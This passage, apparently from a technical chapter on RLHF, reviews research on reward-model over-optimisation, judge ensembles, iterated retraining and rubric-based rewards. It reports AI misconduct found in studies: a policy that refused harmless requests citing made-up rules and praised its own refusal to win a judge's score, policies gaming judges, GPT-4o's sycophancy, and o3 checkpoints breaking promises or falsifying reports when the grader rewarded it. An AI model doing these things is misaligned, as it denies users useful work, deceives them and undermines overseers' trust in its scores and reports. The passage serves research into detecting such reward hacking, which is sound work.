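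This can happen even when the policy has no information about the reward model. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the gold reward is the better but harder to obtain measure that the proxy stands in for. Over-optimisation begins when the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take a huge number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those pairs. They then optimised answers against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

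For best-of-n selection, the gold reward followed a simple formula:

gold gain = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones, so d measures how far selection has moved from where it started. The constant a is the initial rate of improvement, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

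KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives:

| d | KL | Samples per prompt | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 in this example. Choosing the best of 22,000 answers is no better than choosing the best of six, and at d = 4 all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from runs of up to 1,000 samples and confirmed it with a run of up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2, so the last row is an extrapolation.

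Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different shape, d(a − b·log d), with its own constants. It also needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer can't take a safe KL limit from one method and apply it to the other.

Random noise in the scores cannot explain why the curve turns down. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. The expected true quality of an answer that scores 3 points above average is then 1.5 points above average. Half of the score advantage is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. For the gold reward to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep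 rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons made over-optimisation milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL, so policy size mattered less than one might expect, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

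Methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used as the gold measure.

All these curves measure the gap between a proxy and another model. What raters choose also differs from what people want, and a gold reward model can't reveal that difference.

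### How far to let the policy move

If the gold reward peaks at some distance from the starting model, one remedy is to stop training there. The KL penalty is meant to do something similar by penalizing distance. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward at any given KL, so the penalty did no more than early stopping would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

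Early stopping takes few resources, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the proxy reward can't be used to tell because it is still rising at that point. Someone has to compare answers from successive checkpoints using a measure that wasn't used in training, preferably human judgement. DeepSeek stopped early based on experience when it used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training.

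Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the stopping point to the amount of preference data. Their argument treats optimisation as picking the best of many answers whose quality follows a normal distribution. The best of n such answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, so it can't support a choice among more than that. Adding a limit K on the KL divergence gives a best achievable gain that grows roughly as

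√min(K, log M)

Once K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the data no longer support further optimisation. Doubling M raises log M by only 0.7, so the model can move very little further.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, while M itself explained only 57.1 percent. Log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of steeply diminishing returns. They tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates KL-penalised training, but did not train a policy. Because reinforcement learning uses KL so differently, the rule is better for judging whether more data will help than for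 setting K in a training run.

### Averaging several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should reduce the effect of each mistake. Suppose one of five reward models overrates padded answers by 2 points. The mean score is then off by 0.4, and the median may not change. But if all five overrate padded answers by 2 points, the mean and the median are both off by 2.

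In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models' mistakes differ. They pre-trained a small language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The preference data left much of the scoring undetermined, so models trained on it could score the same answers differently.

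Ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single models, and they worked best when their members came from different pre-training runs. Members from the same run shared many errors. The team also had to put the models' scores on a common level before combining them, because scores learned from comparisons have no fixed level.

Even in the best ensembles, the reward models shared faults that the policies learned to exploit. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. *Helping or Herding?* also found that a KL penalty and an ensemble work better together than either does alone, which makes sense because the penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point and the ensemble removes some of the reward models' errors.

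*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the errors of an ensemble's members average out to zero, the shortfall in gold reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. Quadrupling the ensemble therefore halves the shortfall. If the members share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to what that bias rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes such a case on school mathematics, where the true accuracy is easy to check. Training a policy on the judgements of several models gave a smoother reward than using one model. But as with a single evaluator, accuracy rose at first and later fell while the reward kept climbing. Ensembles therefore help against accidental errors but offer little protection against a preference that most language models share.

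### Retraining on the policy's new answers

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons once the policy has changed, retrain the reward model on them and continue. This targets the main cause of the downturn, because the new comparisons include the kind of answer the reward model has begun to misjudge. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that if k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d, while going from three to four adds only 0.29·b·d. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each retrained reward model starts afresh with the same constants.

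Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human raters and compared new answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most versions of the method the gains diminished after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

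Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones, probably because a reward model trained only on recent answers can stop penalising the faults in earlier ones. Restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version each round was safer than continuing with the latest version, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. However, a restarted policy has to relearn what it gained in the previous round. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for current models.

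Of these remedies, retraining has the strongest case because it corrects the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy now produces. But if whoever labels those answers makes the same mistakes as the reward model, retraining on their comparisons will reinforce those mistakes.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

In the studies above, the gold reward was a fixed standard that the policy could fail to meet. In a 2026 experiment by Meta and Yale University, the policy learned to exploit the gold reward as well. The paper, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues), tested whether judges that reason before scoring work better for training than judges that don't.

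Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as their gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9 on how well they followed the user's instruction, with helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness as further criteria. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

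Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and collapsed later, but none prevented the collapse. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and all four runs ended in reward hacking.

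The 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, because the scores of policies trained with them also kept rising under the gold judge. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly sped up.

The researchers then read 100 outputs from the best-scoring Llama policy. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary, harmless request by citing rules it had made up, and added text that praised the refusal as correct. The gold judge gave these answers close to full marks, even though a person asking for an essay would have received nothing useful.

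The team had seen similar tricks in early trials, so they had already instructed the gold judge to mark down answers designed to win a high score. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it.

The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent, compared with 89.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2 for Gemini 2.5. It did less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, with 39.1 percent, and the two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level. But a second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts. It had learned a related trick, adding requirements the user had never made and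 then meeting them. An ensemble of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 might well have scored such answers highly too.

Liu and colleagues then varied the judges to find out what had made the difference. In the table, agreement is with the gold judge's scores on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Collapsed |
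| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4B, with distillation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, with distillation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average than with high effort |
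| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium effort |

How often a judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed answers was a poor predictor of how well policies trained against it would score. The 4-billion-parameter judge with distillation agreed with the gold judge less often than the non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge did, and only slightly more often than the same 4-billion-parameter model without distillation. Yet the gold judge scored policies trained against the distilled judge far higher than policies trained against either of the other two.

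Longer reasoning also helped. The judges wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. But reasoning alone wasn't enough for the judges without distillation.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from detailed supervision of its reasoning, beyond the final score. Their results could also have a less encouraging explanation. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably learns to make the same scoring errors, so a policy that exploits those errors gets high scores from both. Judges trained in other ways make errors that the gold judge doesn't, so policies that exploit them get very low gold scores. If so, both groups of policies were hacking their judges, but the gold scores revealed it in only one group.

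The slow gains before the sudden rise may have been real improvements, but we can't tell from the gold scores. The study is therefore weak evidence that reasoning judges make policies more useful, but strong evidence that a high score from a capable judge can mean very little. People exposed the problem by reading a hundred answers. This is much simpler than what Liu and colleagues suggest for future work, which is to train judges on adversarial answers, update the judges' instructions during training and combine several judges.

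### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People's approval can also be a misleading reward. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began to restore the previous version the next day.

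According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several rewards at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

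Thumbs ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and they rate it moments after reading it. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an enthusiastic yes but a month later regret having quit. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

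OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. However, OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the update, so the trial was a poor independent check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the user data was positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

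OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics are good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before release.

The company described its diagnosis as an early assessment and did not publish a test with the thumbs reward removed, so it is uncertain how much that reward contributed. Still, the episode shows a limit of the remedies above. A larger reward model or more ratings would have improved predictions of users' thumbs ratings, but would not have fixed the problem, because the ratings themselves rewarded agreement. A separate measure of the quality that the new reward put at risk would have helped.

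### When a model pursues the grader's approval

In the examples so far, the policy could have exploited its reward without knowing anything about what was scoring it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues didn't consider policies that actively manipulate their reward model, because they thought the models of the time weren't capable enough. Trial and error could have produced the self-praise in the Meta and Yale experiment, although it looks like manipulation. To tell manipulation from the results of trial and error, researchers have to find out whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader.

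Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied reward-seeking with OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it believes that good behaviour earns the reward.

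Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because pursuing either one leads to the same behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs so that the two conflicted. They did this by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated the new belief as an established fact. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test.

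A simple version of the experiment would teach the model that the grader likes a certain coding style and see whether it adopts that style. But the model might infer that users like the style too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers avoided this by training two copies of the model with opposite beliefs:

1. The first copy learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B.
2. The second copy learns that the grader prefers style B and users prefer style A.
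3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers subtract the second copy's rate of style A from the first copy's.

If the first copy uses style A 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap. The study also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, with a fictional European Union law. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified that party every time.

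They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

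A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
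|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the late gap. By then, the model kept its promise mostly when it believed the grader would reward it for doing so. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

Learning to hack rewards also seems to make a model more reward-seeking. The researchers' blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes two models that Redwood Research trained to hack rewards. The average gap on a choice of coding style was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the behavior only weakly.

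The study's o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Nearly all the tests involved coding or similar agent tasks, where a model has had many chances to learn what a grader checks, and Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The method also depends on the invented documents. In some settings the models rarely recalled the new beliefs, and the researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general.

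The study gives reason for concern about reward-seeking on essays and advice, where the grader is usually a reward model or judge, but did not measure it there. If a policy trained on such tasks became reward-seeking, some usual remedies would work less well. Retraining the reward model to punish a newly found trick might only teach the policy what the grader now checks, and good behaviour in an evaluation would be weak evidence of how the policy behaves when it believes no one is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, before later stages can teach the model to hide it behind good scores.

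## Writing rubrics as rewards

A scalar reward model gives developers a score without reasons, so they may learn what it rewards only after a policy has exploited it. With a rubric, developers decide in advance what to reward and write it down as a list of weighted criteria, usually for one prompt. A judge then marks each answer against the criteria, so it doesn't have to work out what a good answer needs.

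### From criteria to a score

Someone first writes the criteria for a prompt, including some for mistakes to avoid, and gives each a weight. During training, the judge marks every criterion as met or not for each answer the policy writes, and a program combines the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / sum of all absolute weights

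A rubric for the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | One answer's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Asks about kidney problems and other medicines | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Tells the user to stop taking the tablets (bad) | −4 | Avoided | 4 |

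The answer earns 11 of 14 points, a reward of 0.79. If it also told the user to stop taking the tablets, it would earn 7 of 14, or 0.5. A blank answer would still get 4 of 14, or 0.29, for avoiding the bad advice.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. Criteria with negative points describe faults, and an answer loses points when it meets them. The score is the answer's total points divided by the sum of the positive points available. In one of the paper's examples, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop. The answer earns 7 points for recommending fluids, but 0 of 8 for clotting factor because it gives no specific dose, and 0 of 10 because it doesn't tell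 the clinician to call for help at once. It also loses 10 points under a negative criterion for not telling the clinician to call for help, so it ends with −3 of 25 points, or −0.12.

Under the HealthBench formula, the three ibuprofen answers would score 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The gaps between them are in the same proportion as before, because both formulas depend on points earned minus points lost. GRPO's normalisation therefore gives the same advantages with either formula. The formulas differ in training only if developers raise negative scores to zero, which gives bad answers the same score as worse ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes this step in its description of the standard method.

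### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a Scale AI study, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubrics make better rewards than a judge's overall impression. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers. Guided by the reference answers, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, one essential criterion required the answer to recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours.

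They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted average. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. Marking 7.5 criteria separately for 16 answers takes 120 judgements per prompt, while implicit aggregation takes 16.

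Implicit aggregation did slightly better overall. Compared with training on a judge's direct scores from 1 to 10, it produced relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond. If the baseline scored 35 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a 7 percent relative gain would be about 2.5 points. Part of the HealthBench gain may come from the resemblance between training and test, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the benchmark. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the policy learned something general.

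A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's direct score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
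| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer without a rubric helped about as much as a rubric without a reference answer, and combining the two worked better than either one. Much of the rubrics' benefit in the main experiment may therefore have come from the expert knowledge in the reference answers. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

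### Who writes the rubric

Experts know which omissions matter, but their time is expensive. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues gathered human-written rubrics for 3,364 training prompts, with 49,082 criteria in total, for *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). Policies trained on these rubrics scored 61.0 percent on held-out general prompts, compared with 58.8 percent for policies trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote. The test rubrics were also human-written, which may have favoured the policies trained on human-written rubrics.

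A strong model can write rubrics for any number of prompts, and the HealthBench results suggest that its rubrics can match physicians' if it has a good reference answer. The reference answer seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. Without a reference answer, rubrics written by six models, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o, led to scores between 31.1 and 34.2 percent.

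Developers can also train a smaller model to write rubrics, which avoids paying for a frontier model on every new prompt. They then need a way to tell whether one rubric is better than another.

### Rubric-ARROW

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric generator and a judge using ordinary preference pairs. Both start from Qwen3-8B. The generator reads only the prompt and writes criteria that are either hard rules, with a weight of 3, or more general principles, with a weight of 1. The judge marks one answer at a time.

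Instead of counting each mark as 0 or 1, the method uses the judge's confidence:

criterion score = P("true") − P("false")

The score for each criterion is the probability the judge gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false". If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for one answer and 0.6 for another, the criterion scores are 0.8 and 0.2, although both answers pass. An answer's overall score is the weighted average of its criterion scores.

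Training starts with a short round of fine-tuning on existing rubrics and on marks from GPT-5-mini. The two models then take turns learning through GRPO:

1. **The judge learns while the generator stays fixed.** The judge scores both answers in a pair several times. Each score for the preferred answer earns a reward of 1 if it is above the other answer's average, and each score for the rejected answer earns 1 if it is below the preferred answer's average. Suppose the preferred answer gets 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the rejected one gets 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.3, so the 0.2 and the second 0.6 earn nothing and the other four scores earn 1.
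2. **The generator learns while the judge stays fixed.** The generator writes several rubrics for the prompt, and the judge scores both answers with each. A rubric earns +1 if the preferred answer scores higher and −1 otherwise. The shortest successful rubric earns 1.1 if the successful ones average at least five criteria, which discourages padding.

Comparing each score with an average reduces the effect of noise. If the scores vary normally and the true gap between the two answers equals the standard deviation σ of that noise, a single score for the better answer beats a single score for the other 76 percent of the time. The probability of beating an average of n scores is

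Φ(gap / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With six scores, this is 82 percent.

On ten sets of comparisons, average accuracy was 69.3 percent after fine-tuning and 73.1 percent after three rounds of alternating training. Without the bonus for short rubrics, the latter figure fell to 72.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues then used the finished system to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The policy's average on IFEval and the chat test AlpacaEval rose from 56.1 to 65.4, against 63.0 with rewards from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Four of the six scores in that average come from IFEval, whose explicit instructions are easy to turn into criteria. But the policy trained with the finished system also scored higher on AlpacaEval after a correction for answer length, at 49.3 against 45.6.

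A rubric generator may help a judge pick the preferred answer yet still describe the task's requirements poorly. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, measured both properties in ReVeR, their rubric generator and judge. Reinforcement learning on preference pairs raised average accuracy from 68.1 to 69.1 percent. But agreement with expert rubrics on instruction-following prompts fell from 46.3 to 38.1, on a scale that penalises both missing and extra criteria. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. A developer who trains a generator this way should therefore check the rubrics it writes as well as the judge's accuracy.

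### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will do. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where one criterion requires the answer to mention that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds irrelevant chemistry can meet this criterion as well as one that doesn't, and the rubric gives no credit for a useful remark about how specific the test is.

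Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control model writes another eight. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. For each of the eight pairs, o3-mini looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. The model merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
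4. GPT-4.1-mini marks the policy's answers against the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The table shows win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on general prompts:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Judge's direct score | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Model-written rubric | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% |
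| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Human-written, plus OnlineRubrics (previous policy as control) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

OnlineRubrics raised the human-written rubric's AlpacaEval result by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after correction for length, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. The correction also removes the advantage of human-written rubrics over model-written ones. On all three measures, however, drawing criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers worked better than drawing them from single answers.

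Marking answers takes more work as a rubric grows, so some criteria have to be dropped. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes how this is done in training DR Tulu, a model that writes research reports. The training process permanently keeps an initial set of criteria based on web searches. Of the criteria added later, it drops any on which all answers in a GRPO group get the same mark and keeps those whose marks vary most. A criterion with identical marks adds the same amount to every score, so dropping it saves work without changing the ranking. But the marks that vary most can also be the least reliable, so it makes sense to check whether the judge gives the same answer the same mark each time.

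*EvoRubrics* (2026) instead trains the rubric generator alongside the policy, so that criteria can start easy and become more demanding. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent revise the whole reward system after examining the policy's answers. The trained policy scored 2.1 points higher than the starting policy in writing and 4.8 points higher in roleplay. When criteria change during training, developers need a fixed test of progress, such as the human-written rubrics that Rezaei and colleagues held out.

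### Marking and combining the criteria

With a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. An answer about ibuprofen that omits the blood-pressure warning but meets the other criteria earns 9 of 14 points. An answer that gives the warning and avoids the bad advice, but meets no other criteria, also earns 9. If the warning is essential, the first answer should score lower.

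*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this by setting the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. This suits safety requirements, but partial credit may be more useful early in training, when every answer in a group may fail.

Yes-or-no marks are easy for people to check, but they often produce ties. Graded marks distinguish more answers, though a judge may not use the scale consistently. ReVeR combines the two by giving each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle a score from 0 to 100:

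score = number of hard rules met + average principle score / 101

Scores on the principles affect the ranking only among answers that meet the same number of hard rules. An answer that meets three rules and averages 60 on the principles scores 3.59, while one that meets two rules and is perfect on the principles scores 2.99.

Rubric-ARROW breaks ties another way, by using the judge's confidence, but the evidence for this method is mixed. On pairs from the benchmark InfoBench, yes-or-no marks left 140 ties, and the confidence scores ranked 98 of them correctly. On IFBench they ranked 68 of 115 ties correctly, while random confidence values ranked 67 correctly. The confidence scores raised overall accuracy on IFBench from 57 to 71 percent if a tie counts as an error, but yes-or-no marks alone already reached 70 percent if a tie counts as half right. Breaking ties at random can do harm because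 GRPO amplifies even tiny differences in reward.

Weighting the criteria in a rubric seems to matter less than including the minor ones. In a test by Gunjal and colleagues, policies scored 38.8 percent on HealthBench when the rubrics had no importance labels and 37.2 percent when they did. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent. Weights are still worth setting when one failure would make an answer dangerous.

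Developers usually hide the rubric from the policy, since users won't supply one. But a policy that rarely meets the criteria may need help finding better answers. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) shows the policy the rubric during training, then teaches it to answer the same way when given only the prompt. This gives the policy a target for every token instead of one score per answer.

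Some criteria are easier to check with code. Liu and Wang give the example of a request for college advice that had to contain the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR's judge, which can run Python, counted the p's and chose the first answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a judge without tools, wrote nearly the same rule but chose the second answer every time.

In GRPO training, ReVeR raised the share of IFEval prompts on which the policy followed every instruction from 72.1 to 76.0 percent, while Rubric-ARM lowered it to 63.4 percent. Rubric-ARM also compares answers in pairs, so tools may not explain the whole difference. But counting with a program has a clear advantage over relying on a judge's reading, because a policy can't change the count by claiming to have met the limit.

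### What a written list leaves out

The main argument for rubrics is that people can read and change them. If a policy starts giving dismissive medical advice, developers can look up which criteria its answers met, add one about tone and continue training. With a scalar reward model, they would have to collect new comparisons and hope that retraining had the intended effect. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise consider rubrics easier to interpret and control than a single overall rating. Explicit aggregation preserves more of this benefit than implicit aggregation, where one overall score hides how much each criterion counted. Even with explicit aggregation, the judge may mark a clear criterion incorrectly.

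The main objection to rubrics is that they reward what is easy to list. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual score measures how much of the required content an answer covers, but not whether the rest is correct or necessary. In RubricHub, a widely used training dataset, 90.2 percent of criteria require something to be present and only 8.6 percent require something to be absent. An answer about ibuprofen could earn all 14 points on its rubric and still give the wrong maximum dose in an unnecessary paragraph. Training on such scores can make answers longer and less accurate.

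This imbalance is hard to correct in advance, because the facts a good answer needs are limited in number but the possible mistakes are not. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes the policy would make. The problem is probably worse for essays and stories, where a rubric can easily require a clear thesis or a consistent narrator but not an original idea. Criteria written after seeing the policy's answers can catch some of what the first list missed, but only if the model writing the new criteria notices what was missed.

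## How rubric rewards fail and how to detect it

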